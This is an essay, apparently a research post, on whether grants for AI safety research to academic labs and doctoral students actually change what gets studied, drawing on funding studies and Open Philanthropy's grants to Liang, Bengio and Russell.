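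Other differences raise the price of getting a professor to change topics. Many scientists who apply to the NIH badly need the money, while a famous machine learning lab may be choosing whether to accept a fifth or sixth grant. NIH calls also cover subjects that any medical school would respect, whereas in 2017 many computer scientists did not respect AI safety. It is hard to tell whether these differences outweigh the ones that lower the price. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues note in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* that most studies of how funding affects research direction concern health. Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for machine learning.

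My best guess would be useless without one, but the fourfold ratio is at least a reason not to assume that a professor who accepts safety money has greatly changed what they study.

### Project descriptions change more than papers

In *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*, Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues compared what researchers proposed with what they later published. They used a text classifier to sort 26,510 American and European health projects, and the resulting papers, into five types ranging from basic biomedical research to health management and policy.

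The European Union writes a new set of research priorities about every seven years, and by 2015 it wanted research closer to patients. In the program that covered 2008 to 2014, basic biomedical research was about as common as most of the other types. In the next program, it made up less than 5% of projects, and more than a third were about health management and policy. The American programs in the comparison relied mostly on scientists' own proposals and changed much less. In one of them, basic biomedical research fell from about 72% of projects to 67%.

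The European papers moved in the same direction as the projects, but not as far. Basic biomedical research declined but remained a substantial part of what the researchers published. *Navigating the Future of Health Research*, a post about the comparison, is right that the changes "are not merely rhetorical", though some may have been.

Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues warn that proposals are written to please funders and papers to please journals, so a classifier might label them differently even when the research is the same. Their results for the European Research Council, which funds scientists without setting topics, make this less worrying. The classifier labeled more than 80% of the council's projects and more than 70% of its papers as basic biomedical research. If papers sounded more "basic" than proposals, the papers should have had the higher share.

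In the group sessions behind *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, many Dutch and Swiss researchers said that scientists tailor their topics and methods to what they think will win funding. One medical researcher described large proposals written to bring in income, a small fraction of which went to the basic research the professors actually cared about. By that account, most of the money pays for the work the funder asked for, and the rest goes to what the professors were already studying.

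The European figures can't show how many individual researchers changed topics, because the new program may have funded different people. Once Open Philanthropy had chosen Liang and Bengio, it could get different research only if those two professors changed their work, which is probably harder to bring about than funding other people.

### Threats, and applicants who move without winning

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) follows American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China before relations between the countries worsened. They had more trouble getting funding and tended to change topics. Those who kept their old topics lost more federal money than similar scientists without Chinese collaborators, while those who switched showed no significant difference. The switchers may have been more adaptable to begin with, but evidently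 many established scientists can change topics when keeping their old ones would mean losing funding.

*Science under Threat?* (2026) studies how economists responded when the US government began to scrutinize research that contained certain words, many of them about gender, race or the environment. Economists at universities that depended heavily on federal money cut their use of these words more than economists elsewhere. About half of the decline within the United States came from papers whose central question concerned one of those subjects, so economists changed their topics as well as their wording. They produced no fewer papers. Economics needs little laboratory equipment, which makes it a better comparison for machine learning than vaccine research is. But avoiding a subject is easier than learning a new one, and a threat to a whole university's funding frightens people much more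 than missing out on a grant.

A professor who has just lost a federal award and is offered a safety grant may face both pressures, because funding has ended for the old subject and is available for the new one. As a result, $334,400 a year could change what professors study more in 2026 than it did in 2017.

The result hardest to reconcile with the view that money itself changes research comes from Mancuso and Broström (2026). They matched scientists who had applied to targeted calls with similar scientists who had not, and compared how each group's topics changed. Applicants moved toward the subject of the call more than non-applicants did, but funded and unfunded applicants moved at a similar rate.

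Perhaps the applicants were already heading that way and the call only helped the funder find them, in which case the grants changed nobody's direction. Or perhaps preparing an application changed their minds, by making them read the literature and think of projects they wanted to do even without the grant. Some rejected applicants may also have found the money elsewhere. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have separated these effects. Myers, by contrast, found that winning did alter scientists' trajectories, so the question is still open even for biomedicine.

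### Persuasion instead of price

If preparing an application can change a scientist's interests, a funder may get much of what it wants before it awards the main grant. Open Philanthropy's dealings with Liang fit this idea fairly well. Open Philanthropy in effect bought some of a busy professor's attention with the $25,000 described in its *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant*.

The funder planned to keep that attention afterward. Besides the reviews every six months, it hoped for informal conversations about once a month if both sides had time, and it wanted to put Liang in touch with its technical advisors, other grantees and other AI research organizations. At the reviews it would ask whether Liang's team had formed any new perspectives on the problems. It thought that if it didn't renew the grant, the most likely reason would be that Liang had decided AI alignment wasn't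 a good fit for him or his students. That it worried more about fit than about the papers suggests it wasn't simply trying to buy four years of safety research.

The difference matters because a professor who takes up safety research only for the money has reason to leave when it runs out, while one who has come to think the subject important may keep going and may even add other funds. Suppose Liang's lab had spent nothing on safety, and the grant led it to add $50,000 a year of its own flexible money to the $334,400. Additionality would then be 115%, which is impossible in the simple budget model, where the lab's preferences never change.

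But persuasion can also weaken the case for the large grant. If the discussions in the spring of 2017 had already convinced Liang, the lab might have done some safety research that autumn with other money. That research would be part of the baseline for the $1.3 million grant, and should be credited to the $25,000 planning grant instead. Open Philanthropy could have funded 53 planning grants of that size for the price of the larger one.

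Fifty-three professors might not have accepted $25,000 planning grants. Liang was talking to a funder that might soon give more than a million dollars, and the same conversations would have been much less attractive for only $25,000. A funder could have reached some professors more cheaply through workshops, visits or a persuasive former student. But a workshop would have been less likely to lead any of them to spend much time on the research itself, and people often become interested in a problem by working on it. A fifth of Liang's research time over four years adds up to nearly ten months of full-time work, which is more than a planning grant can pay for.

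The only change of mind that Open Philanthropy recorded was that of its own program officer for AI risk, Daniel Dewey. Dewey was at first skeptical about a line of research, but Liang persuaded Dewey that it was likely to be useful. If Liang was right, Open Philanthropy could then choose better grants, but this added no research if Liang was already planning the work. Regular contact brings the views of a funder and a professor closer together, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whose views changed.

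### Making a fringe subject respectable

Grants might also change research by changing what other academics think of AI safety. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently, most academics regarded alignment and the people worried about existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra compared the attitude to the suspicion people feel toward someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A professor who took up the subject then risked looking foolish to colleagues, and grant money does not directly compensate for that risk.

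A large grant to a respected professor could reduce this risk for everyone else. It gives the professor an ordinary academic reason to work on the subject, and doubtful colleagues see someone they admire publishing on it in the usual places. Liang thought the research would also clarify how existing work on reliable machine learning related to the risks of advanced AI, which might attract more and better researchers. For this purpose, it is worth funding a famous professor, even one who already has plenty of other funding, as famous professors usually do.

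Money can have the opposite effect if colleagues conclude that the professor is doing the work for the money. In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about why academics were taking up mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." They were describing researchers in language processing, and students looking for advisors had put pressure on some of them. It is therefore hard to say how much of the change came from grants and how much from the students.

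AI safety has become more respectable since 2017, for many reasons besides the early grants. Language models became good enough to alarm people who had never heard of Open Philanthropy, and AI companies began to hire safety researchers. Applications to MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. A few grants totaling $2.4 million a year can't explain most of this change. They may have mattered more at the start, when a young professor who wanted to work on safety could point to Bengio, Russell or Liang and seem less eccentric. Any resulting research in the young professor's own lab would be additional, even though the grants didn't pay for it.

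## Doctoral students as the channel of change

About three doctoral students, working more or less full time, were to do most of the research on Liang's 2017 grant. This suggests that supporting students is a better reason to give safety money to rich labs than trying to redirect professors. The professor's agenda may barely change, but a funded place lets a student choose safety research, and the student may then spend five years and later a career on it.

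To add safety research through a doctoral student, the grant has to create a place that wouldn't otherwise have existed. The person who fills it has to be someone who would otherwise have done something else, either because they wouldn't have joined the lab or because they would have joined anyway but picked another subject. The student then has to work on safety. If the funder wants a safety researcher, and not just a few safety papers, the student also has to stay in the field after graduating.

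Any of these can fail while the others succeed. The lab may use the grant to pay students it has already admitted. It may admit someone who would otherwise have studied safety at another university, which adds no safety student to the field. The student may drift toward the topics that others in the lab study, or may write an excellent thesis on robustness and then take a job in online advertising.

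### When outside money pays for students

Ehrenberg, Rees and Brewer (1993), in *How Would Universities Respond to Increased Federal Support for Graduate Students?*, measured how often outside money creates new places. They used records from 200 American universities for fall 1983 and fall 1984 to test whether a university paid for fewer science and engineering students when outsiders paid for more.

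Universities that care a lot about research tend to win more outside grants and also to spend more of their own money on students, so Ehrenberg and colleagues compared each university with itself a year earlier:

change in university-funded students = a × change in science degrees awarded + b × change in science staff + c × change in outside-funded students

c would be 0 if universities ignored outside money, and −1 if they paid for one fewer student for each one that outsiders paid for. The estimate was between −0.22 and −0.23, so when outsiders paid for 100 more students, universities paid for 22 or 23 fewer, and the total rose by 77 or 78. Money from the federal government, foreign sources, and American companies and nonprofits had similar effects, which makes the result more useful for judging a private grant. Universities seemed to make the whole adjustment within a year.

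Outside money replaced university money only at the big research universities, then defined as those that awarded at least 50 doctorates and received at least $33.5 million in federal research money a year. The study's coefficients add up to about 25 to 29 fewer university-funded students per 100 at a private research university, such as Stanford, and about 40 fewer at a public one, such as Berkeley. The difference between public and private universities wasn't statistically significant.

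Fields also differed:

| Field | Change in university-funded students per 100 more with outside funding |
|---|---|
| Physical sciences | −48 |
| Psychology | −41 |
| Life sciences | −38 |
| Social sciences | −22 |
| Engineering | −20 |
| Mathematical sciences | −10 (not statistically significant) |
| Environmental sciences | +25 |

The study's enrollment figures group computer science with mathematics, so the mathematical sciences are probably the best match for a machine learning lab.

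Universities moved some of the money they saved to other fields. When outside funders supported 100 more students elsewhere in science and engineering, universities paid for about four more in the mathematical sciences, four more in the social sciences and two more in psychology, though only the effect on the mathematical sciences was statistically significant. A safety grant to a computer scientist could similarly end up supporting a student in a department unrelated to AI. Ehrenberg and colleagues had no data on the humanities, so they couldn't tell whether students there benefited too.

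They called the overall response "quite small", and their data may have exaggerated it, because the records gave only each student's main source of support. If a student with a $15,000 tuition waiver from the university won a $16,000 federal fellowship, the records showed a switch from university to federal support, although the university still paid for the waiver.

In a comment published with the study, the economist Michael McPherson pointed out an error in the other direction. Suppose a federal fellowship replaces a $15,000 university fellowship. The university gives $5,000 of the savings to a student who would have had nothing and spends the other $10,000 elsewhere. It still supports the same number of students, so the study would find no replacement, even though two-thirds of the money has left student support.

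### Three students on a safety grant

At the average rate, a grant for three students creates about 2.3 new places. It creates about 2.2 at the rate for private research universities and about 2.7 at the rate for mathematical sciences.

I would not rely on these numbers for a lab like Liang's. They describe whole universities in 1984, and a single lab might create three places or none. They also cover only replacement that saves the university its own money. If a professor moves a student from an NSF award or a company gift to a safety grant, outside money pays for the student before and after, so the study's method would show no change. Labs with many outside grants can do this easily, as the NIH funding delays showed, so 2.3 is probably too high for a lab that already has safety students.

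More importantly, the study counts students, not their research topics. A lab could add 2.3 students who all work on translation, or add none while three existing students switch from translation to safety. The second outcome is far better for the funder, even though the student count would show no increase.

Even if a grant created 2.3 places, the other requirements would reduce its effect. Suppose 60% of the places went to people who would otherwise have worked on something else, 80% of those people worked mainly on safety, and half of that group stayed in the field. The grant would then add about 1.1 safety students, of whom about 0.55 would become long-term safety researchers. I made up these percentages, but none is especially pessimistic.

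### Who decides how many students a lab has

According to McPherson, a university makes roughly two decisions about graduate students: how many to have and how to pay for them. The number changes slowly, but the funding can change as soon as a grant arrives, because a dean can have the new funder pay for students who are already there. McPherson expected universities to do this first and to expand later if the money kept coming, so a grant would replace more existing funding in the short run than in the long run.

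Because of the academic calendar, a new safety grant will probably pay at first for students who are already enrolled. Open Philanthropy recommended Liang's grant in May 2017, to begin in July, but American doctoral programs have mostly settled their fall classes by mid-April. The grant therefore could not have brought in new students until the fall of 2018, unless Stanford admitted someone in anticipation of it, perhaps encouraged by the planning grant in March. Open Philanthropy expected the lab to spend the money about evenly over four years, so in the first year the grant probably paid for students already at Stanford.

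A student who arrived in 2018 would have had less than three years on the grant before it ended in July 2021. The median American doctorate took 6.9 years in 1988, according to Ehrenberg and colleagues, and even a quick one in computer science usually takes more than three. A professor who admits a safety student on a grant like this therefore has to find other money for the rest of the degree. If that money would otherwise have gone to a different subject, the grant leads to more safety research than it pays for.

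Supervision often limits a famous lab before money does. If each student needs three hours a week of meetings, comments on drafts and help with experiments, 12 students take 36 hours, and the professor still has to teach. A safety student may need more than three hours in a lab that is new to the subject, because the older students can't answer the questions they normally would. David Krueger, the Montréal professor who described how academics once saw alignment as fringe, had seven doctoral students in an earlier job at Cambridge. He let them direct their own research, according to *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*. That saves some time, but a professor who does the same with 20 students is hardly supervising them.

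Admissions also limit the number of doctoral students. A department may give each professor only one or two places a year, and a professor may see only a few applicants worth supervising for five years. In these cases, a safety grant adds safety research only if it changes who enrols or what they study. Money matters more again in 2026 because some universities have cut doctoral admissions, and a grant may save a place that the department would otherwise have cancelled.

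### Freedom from other people's projects

Doctoral students in leading labs nearly always have stipends, but they may lack permission to spend their time on safety research because the money often comes from a project with obligations to its sponsor.

A student might be paid from a contract to build a speech recognition system by June. The student would rather study whether language models conceal what they know, but nobody else is available to finish the system. A safety grant with the same stipend and no June deadline lets the student switch to that research, and the professor uses the contract's money to hire another student for the speech project. The lab now has one more person working on safety. In this example the grant is fully additional, even though the safety student was already in the lab with a secure income.

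A student doesn't need the grant for this purpose if they have an unrestricted fellowship or if their professor already has flexible money to spare. The value of the grant depends on which obligations it removes, and these can't be seen from the stipend alone.

Open Philanthropy wrote in *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) that it wanted Bengio's students to have this freedom. But the professor still decides which students to put on the grant, and a busy professor may be tempted to choose the ones whose existing projects fit.

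### David Krueger and the Montréal institute

Students can also change what their professors think. The best-known example in this field is Krueger, a graduate student at Bengio's institute (now Mila) when Open Philanthropy made its grant. In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, an online discussion of the news, one commenter wrote that Krueger ran safety meetups there and had "played a significant role" in getting Bengio more interested in AI safety. The person who started the discussion instead credited a Future of Life Institute conference, and remembered Bengio as rather dismissive of it three years earlier.

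Krueger's own statements confirm part of the story. He told Canadian legislators that he took Geoffrey Hinton's online course on deep learning in 2012, and that he was already worried about human extinction when he then went to study under Bengio. He hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry, but found that nobody there was really thinking about the problem. He says he has talked about it at every opportunity for more than a decade. Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* quotes him giving the same reason for entering AI, and *Diary of a Doomer*, a first-person essay that appears to be his, tells the same story about Hinton's course. He does not claim in any of these sources to have changed Bengio's mind.

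Bengio's recollections make it look doubtful that students played a large role. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, an interview recorded in 2023, he said he had supervised Krueger's master's degree and knew about his student's concern, but "didn't really pay too much attention to this". He began to see the problem as difficult when he read Stuart Russell's book in 2019, and changed his mind in the winter of 2023 because of GPT. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio wrote that he had been glad other people studied safety but was content to continue his own research on reasoning. He thanks 15 people at the end, including Krueger.

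These memories are hard to reconcile with what Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017, when it found "significant overlap" between Bengio's perspective on safety and its own and described him as excited to take part. People who change their minds dramatically may understate their earlier concern. Or Bengio may have thought safety was a worthwhile subject for his students without worrying much about extinction himself. Open Philanthropy had talked to several of his students before making the grant, and Krueger or others like him could have persuaded Bengio to accept money for a subject he didn't plan to study much.

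If so, the Montréal case supports the claim that a professor's agenda barely changes while students do the safety research. It also makes it harder to judge whether the grant paid for additional research, since Krueger had come to Montréal to work on AI because of its danger and would surely have kept thinking about it without Open Philanthropy's money. The grant could have added research by giving him more time, or by reassuring other students, since Krueger says researchers feared that discussing extinction would hurt their careers.

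### Jacob Steinhardt and the 2017 Stanford grant

Open Philanthropy planned to judge Liang's grant partly by how well his program brought students into the field. Jacob Steinhardt completed a doctorate with Liang during the grant, became a professor at Berkeley and now runs a lab that receives safety grants of its own. But he was interested in safety long before the grant, so the program may not have brought him into the field.

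| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Wins a Hertz Fellowship; helps found a summer program for gifted teenagers that later taught AI safety |
| 2014 | Publishes first papers with Liang |
| June 2015 | Writes an essay on making AI systems safe in the short and long term |
| 2016 | Co-authors the paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that set much of the early safety agenda |
| July 2017 | Liang's grant begins |
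| 2018 | Publishes two papers with Liang and Aditi Raghunathan on provable defenses against adversarial attacks |
| Fall 2019 | Due to join the Berkeley faculty |

Most of these dates come from the website Steinhardt kept as a student. Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt* confirms the fellowship, which went to him, not to Liang's lab. If it lasted five years, it would have run out about when the safety grant began, so Liang may have needed money for Steinhardt's final year. A student with this record would very probably have stayed in the field, and even in the lab, without a grant from Open Philanthropy.

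An evaluator could easily make this mistake with papers too. Steinhardt and Liang had a paper on defenses against corrupted training data at a conference in December 2017, five months after the grant began, but submissions were due in May.

*AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt* (Kumar, 2016) describes an even odder example, an earlier grant of $88,050 that the Future of Life Institute recommended for the summer program for high school students. The publications listed under the award include a paper by Steinhardt and Liang on estimating a model's errors without labeled data. It is a good safety paper, but the summer program can't have contributed much to it.

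Steinhardt may have influenced Liang more than the grant influenced Steinhardt. The three research interests on Steinhardt's student website closely match three of the four topics that Liang proposed to Open Philanthropy: algorithms with provable security against attack, formal guarantees about how models behave, and methods that estimate their own uncertainty. A student and supervisor who write papers together naturally share interests, so the match doesn't show who persuaded whom. But if Steinhardt helped interest Liang in safety, he helped bring about the grant rather than being a result of it.

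The grant could still have added a lot through less visible students. Raghunathan worked with Steinhardt and Liang on both 2018 papers, and without a safety grant, another student in that position might have had to work on a different sponsor's project. To learn what the grant added, a funder should ask about such students and give very little weight to the famous student.

Funding Steinhardt's own lab seems more likely to create student places. Open Philanthropy later recommended $1,111,000 over three years so that he could pay students to work on robustness, value learning and related topics. A new professor has few students, time to supervise more and few other funders. Postdoctoral fellowships have also had a larger measured effect than grants to established scientists, which suggests that funding makes more difference early in a career. But Steinhardt would probably have steered his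 students toward safety whoever paid them.

### Paying the student directly

A funder can bypass the professor's budget by giving a portable fellowship, which is awarded to a named student and stays with them if they change labs. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) describes about $2.3 million over five years for eight doctoral students, chosen from more than 175 applicants. That is about $58,000 per student per year, compared with about $111,000 for Liang's grant, which also had to cover other costs. Between 2020 and 2022, the program added 25 fellows for about $5.1 million.

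The fellowship protects the student's time well. The professor can't give the money to someone else, and no other sponsor can demand a speech recognition system in return for it. If the student and the professor disagree about whether safety is worth studying, the student can take the money elsewhere.

A fellowship does much less to control how the money it frees is spent. The fellows were already doctoral students or about to become them, and their labs or departments would normally have funded them. A fellowship lets the lab keep that stipend and spend it on anything. If the fellow was going to study safety anyway, the fellowship adds no safety research and frees the whole stipend for other uses.

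A lab grant can do better in this situation. Suppose a lab pays its one safety student from flexible money. If it receives a grant that can pay only for safety and is large enough for three students, it has to find two more to use all the money, so two-thirds of the grant is additional. A fellowship for the existing student would not require the lab to add any. But three fellowships for students stuck on other sponsors' projects could add three safety students, even if their professors had no interest in the subject. A fellowship's additionality depends on whom the funder picks, while a lab grant's depends mostly on the rest of the lab's budget.

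Picking people well for this purpose is difficult. Open Philanthropy looked for academic excellence and an interest in making the long-term effects of AI central to the student's research. Students with both are the most likely to do good safety work, but also the most likely to do it without a fellowship. A funder who cared only about additionality would look for capable applicants who wanted to work on safety but couldn't otherwise. Such a funder would ask applicants what they would do next year without the fellowship, but they would soon learn which answer improved their chances.

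Sometimes the money a fellowship frees stays in safety research. Smitha Milli, one of the 2019 fellows, studied how to align AI systems with human values. Anca Dragan, one of Milli's two advisors, already had a safety gift from Open Philanthropy. If that gift had been paying Milli's stipend, the fellowship would have freed money that Dragan could spend only on other safety work.

Fellowships can also restrict students' research less than lab grants do. Open Philanthropy gave its fellows broad freedom to decide which research was most valuable. Another 2019 fellow, Aidan Gomez, was working on ways to scale neural networks toward trillions of parameters, which many safety researchers would call capabilities research.

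Older university data don't clearly show whether outside fellowships or outside research assistantships displace more university funding for students. In the mathematical sciences, Ehrenberg and colleagues found that 100 more outside fellowships were associated with about 55 fewer university fellowships, while 100 more outside research assistantships, the kind of job a lab grant pays for, were associated with about 44 fewer university assistantships. Universities used some of the savings for other kinds of student support. Across all fields, the estimates imply a loss of about seven university-funded students per 100 outside fellowships and nine per 100 outside assistantships, a difference too small to mean much.

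A fellowship doesn't remove the professor from the decision either. The Future of Life Institute's Vitalik Buterin fellowships require the student to have a place in a doctoral program and an advisor who promises to support work on existential safety. Professors have a reason to promise this when it brings them a student they don't have to fund. One alignment researcher, who knew of about a dozen professors in the institute's network, guessed that only one or two would happily support a student doing truly exploratory work.

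Considering only fungibility, I would choose a fellowship for a student who already has a willing supervisor but has to spend most of the week on another project. For a professor who has no safety students and wants some, a lab grant is better because it gives the lab a reason to recruit them.

### Students who arrive already interested

Krueger and Steinhardt were unusual in deciding that AI might be dangerous before they had a safety grant, a safety lab or many colleagues who agreed. *Diary of a Doomer* describes its author as probably the second person to enter AI largely because of the risk of extinction. Many more people now share that worry, and a student who has it can start working on safety earlier.

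Luke Bailey, a doctoral student at Stanford, is a recent example. As a Harvard undergraduate, he did research at Russell's center in Berkeley, supervised by one of its researchers. He then went to Stanford to work on making AI models safer and more robust, supported by a university fellowship and a Vitalik Buterin fellowship. Open Philanthropy's grant to Russell may deserve some credit for this, since it helped create the center, but a count of the doctoral students the grant paid for would not include Bailey. His two fellowships also show how easily funders can now end up supporting the same promising person.

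Short training programs have become another way into safety research. The rapid growth in applications to MATS suggests that far more people want to try it than a few university labs could admit. Many of them will apply for doctorates having already completed a safety project.

This changes which part of the student argument is likely to fail. In 2017 a top lab could usually pay for another student, but few of its applicants wanted to study safety, so a grant helped mainly by attracting someone who would have chosen another subject. In 2026 plenty of applicants are interested in safety, but there are fewer secure places. A grant is now less likely to change what a student studies and more likely to determine whether a student who has already chosen safety can get into a lab.

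## What evidence could separate additional research from work that would have happened anyway

Suppose four students in a lab with a safety grant write doctoral theses on safety. How much research the grant added depends on how many of them would have done so without it. Nobody can observe that number, because the lab did get the grant, so an evaluator has to estimate it from something else, such as the lab's own past, a similar lab without a grant, or the professor's best guess.

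### Why funded labs would differ anyway

Funded labs might have published more safety papers than unfunded ones even without the grants, so comparing the two could overstate the grants' effect. Open Philanthropy chose professors who already shared its interests, and professors who are about to take up a subject are the most likely to accept money for it.

Adjusting for what each group did beforehand doesn't fully solve this problem. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* (Saygitov, 2014) compared 190 young Russian medical scientists who applied for small grants in 2007. The 46 winners published no more over the next five years than the losers did. The paper then pooled these results with six similar studies from the United States and Europe. Across all seven studies, winners' output rose from 15.0 papers before the competition to 17.6 in an equal period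 afterward, and losers' rose from 11.3 to 12.9.

The winners gained one more paper than the losers, but the grants may not explain the whole gap, because scientists who had already published a lot tended to speed up more whether they won or not. If the winners' output had grown by the same percentage as the losers', they would have gained 2.1 of their 2.6 extra papers without the grants. Saygitov attributes the whole gap to this kind of growth, but such varied studies can't support so strong a conclusion. Safety grants could easily show a similar gap, because a professor with a few safety papers in 2017 may have been going to write many more without a grant.

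### How far one piece of evidence should move an evaluator

A good way to judge any piece of evidence is to ask how much likelier it would be if the grant had added the research than if the research would have happened anyway. The ratio of the two chances tells an evaluator how far to move:

odds afterward = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if the research is additional ÷ chance of the evidence if the research would have happened anyway)

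Suppose an evaluator starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. All the chances in this table are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if additional | Chance if it would have happened anyway | Ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety paper acknowledges the grant | 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% |
| The professor says the grant changed the lab's plans | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| A student writes a first thesis on a topic new to the lab | 40% | 8% | 5 | 83% |
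| The lab has no more safety students after two years than before | 15% | 60% | 0.25 | 20% |

Nearly every paper the grant pays for will acknowledge it, whether or not the lab would have done the work anyway. An evaluator who starts with a 50% probability that the grant added research should therefore stay at 50% after seeing an acknowledgment. A lab's first thesis on a new topic is five times as likely if the grant added research as if it didn't, so seeing one raises the odds that it did to 5 to 1, or 83%.

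A first thesis on a new topic is weaker evidence if the funder picked professors who were already about to change subject, because such a thesis is then more likely even without the grant. If that chance rises from 8% to 20%, the likelihood ratio falls to 2, and the evaluator should be only 67% confident that the grant paid for additional research.

An evaluator can also easily count the same evidence several times. Three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, would give odds of 125 to 1. But three papers from one student's thesis all follow from a single choice of topic, so together they are little more evidence than one paper alone.

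### Acknowledgments

The number of papers that thank a funder doesn't show how much research its grant added. The count is usually high, but it includes papers by new recruits and by students whom the professor moved onto the grant halfway through a thesis. Those existing students might have done the same work without the grant. The count also misses some research that the grant did add, such as the work of a student in another lab who took up safety after reading the funded papers.

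RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* shows how misleading grant acknowledgments can be. RoRI, an institute that studies research funding, examined Norwegian and Swiss programs that paid for research on set topics. Papers that acknowledged these grants had a distinctive focus. But when RoRI looked at everything the same researchers published before, during and after the grant, their topics had changed only gradually, and about as much as those of researchers whose grants had no set topic. One explanation is that researchers acknowledge a targeted grant in the papers that fit its topic and carry on with the rest of their work. RoRI doesn't conclude that targeted grants are ineffective, because the programs varied a lot and it measured only publications.

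Acknowledgments are more informative when they list other funders. If a safety paper also lists the NSF and a company, the lab evidently had other money it could spend on the project, although each funder may have paid for something the others wouldn't.

### What professors and funders expected

The professor knows best what the lab had planned, so it makes sense to ask what the grant changed. If it added research, the professor should be able to name a student the lab couldn't otherwise have admitted, or one who was able to leave another sponsor's project. If the lab only relabeled its work, the answer will probably be vaguer. But a professor who wants a renewal has a reason to exaggerate, and even an honest one may not know what would have happened without the grant. A funder will learn more from a factual question, such as who paid a particular student last September, than from asking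 how much difference the grant made.

Grant recipients can be candid when candor won't hurt them. The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas program pays for risky projects and tells applicants in advance that it accepts failure. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that about a quarter of the program's grantees said their projects had not met their original objectives. A safety funder could likewise promise that professors who say they would have done the work anyway won't be penalized at renewal, though professors might reasonably doubt that promise.

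It also helps to ask researchers before the award how they would use the money, and randomly varying the grant can make their answers more useful. Myers and Tham surveyed researchers about hypothetical grants of random size and length, asking them to choose two strategies for using the money. Because size and length were random, differences in the answers between large and small grants reflected the grants and not the kind of researcher who gets them.

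A safety funder could adapt this design by asking half of a group of professors how many safety students they would have with an unrestricted gift of $334,400 a year, and the other half how many they would have if the gift were earmarked for safety. The difference between the two groups' answers would estimate how many safety students the earmark adds, which is hard to learn from evaluating past grants, although the estimate would still be based on what professors say they would do.

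Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that Russell's center would be spending $2 million a year and be well regarded after two years. It recorded the forecast to make the predictions behind its decisions explicit, so that it could later check their accuracy.

This forecast is about whether the center succeeded, not whether the grant added research. A center might have met both conditions even if another funder had paid for the work, or missed them and still done research that nobody would otherwise have done.

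Open Philanthropy publicly forecast a 50% chance that the center would succeed with the grant. To estimate additionality, it would also have needed to forecast the chance of an equally successful center without the grant. If that second forecast had been 5%, the grant would have raised the chance by 45 percentage points. If it had been 40%, the grant would have raised the chance by only 10 points.

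Nobody could have checked the second forecast for Berkeley, because the grant went ahead. But a funder that wrote such a forecast for every proposal could check the ones for proposals it rejected. If the rejected labs did much more safety research than predicted, the funder was probably also underestimating what its grantees would have done without the grants. It would need a fair number of rejected proposals to detect this, since a single 50% forecast is consistent with either result.

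### Topics measured from text

A lab's papers record its topics without relying on anyone's memory. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023), the working paper behind Mancuso and Broström's comparison of funded and rejected applicants, measured whether Swedish scientists moved toward the subjects of 21 targeted funding calls. The calls attracted 1,234 applications and produced 152 winners. Most of the calls were in subjects such as materials science and biology, but some covered software and cybersecurity.

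Mancuso and Broström trained a program on the titles and abstracts of papers by scientists who could have applied. The program gave extra weight to rare words and reduced the vocabulary to 200 topics, based on which words tended to appear together. It then scored how close each paper was to the text of the call. A scientist's score for a year was the average over that year's papers, smoothed over three years.

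In the five years after a call, applicants moved toward its subject by 0.123 standard deviations more than similar scientists who hadn't applied. Rejected applicants moved by 0.116 more than non-applicants. The difference between winners and rejected applicants was −0.016, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Mancuso and Broström thought applicants had only limited room to propose research already under way, because the calls set the topic, but they couldn't rule it out. Such proposals might explain why winners didn't move further toward the subject than rejected applicants, if the panels favored nearly finished projects and the winners then moved on to something else.

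A score like this can also rise when a lab relabels existing work as safety research. Suppose a lab publishes ten papers a year, one of them on safety. If a grant adds three safety papers, safety's share rises to four papers out of 13, or 31%. If the lab instead relabels three of its existing papers, the share rises further, to four out of ten, or 40%, even though the research hasn't changed.

Counting papers as well as shares would help in this example, because the lab that relabels has published no more than before. Reading beyond the abstract is more reliable. *Science under Threat?*, the study of economists' reactions to government scrutiny, used a language model to classify the context in which each flagged word appeared, and compared the results with the subject codes that economists give their papers. Of the papers classified as being about gender, 35% carried the code for the economics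 of gender, compared with 0.3% of other papers. The study also checked whether word use had changed in the full text as well as the abstract.

An evaluator of safety grants could use similar checks. A lab that has only relabeled its work will tend to mention safety in the introduction and conclusion of its papers but keep the same datasets, baselines and experiments as before. If the lab has changed direction, the experiments should change too. These checks would expose crude relabeling, but they can't establish whether a lab that did change direction would have done so without the grant. Most machine learning labs started working on language models after 2017, and many would have begun testing those models for safety problems whoever was paying.

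### Similar labs without a grant

Comparing funded labs with similar unfunded labs can account for changes in safety research across the whole field. If the number of students doing safety research grows on average by two in funded labs and by one and a half in unfunded labs, the grants appear to have added half a student per lab. Relabeling existing work as safety research would also make funded labs appear to grow faster, unless the evaluator counts students or experiments instead of papers with "safety" in the abstract.

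The labs should be similar in size, seniority, university and earlier research. Mancuso and Broström matched scientists on how close their papers had been to the call in each of the five previous years, so that the groups started on similar paths. Another option is to compare only people who won grants. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen studied a matched sample of 10,475 British scientists, some with grants whose aims the funder had set and others with grants whose aims they had proposed themselves. This removes the difference between people who win grants and people who don't. But it can't remove the difference between a professor who has started to worry about AI and one who hasn't, and that difference may not appear in any record from before the grant.

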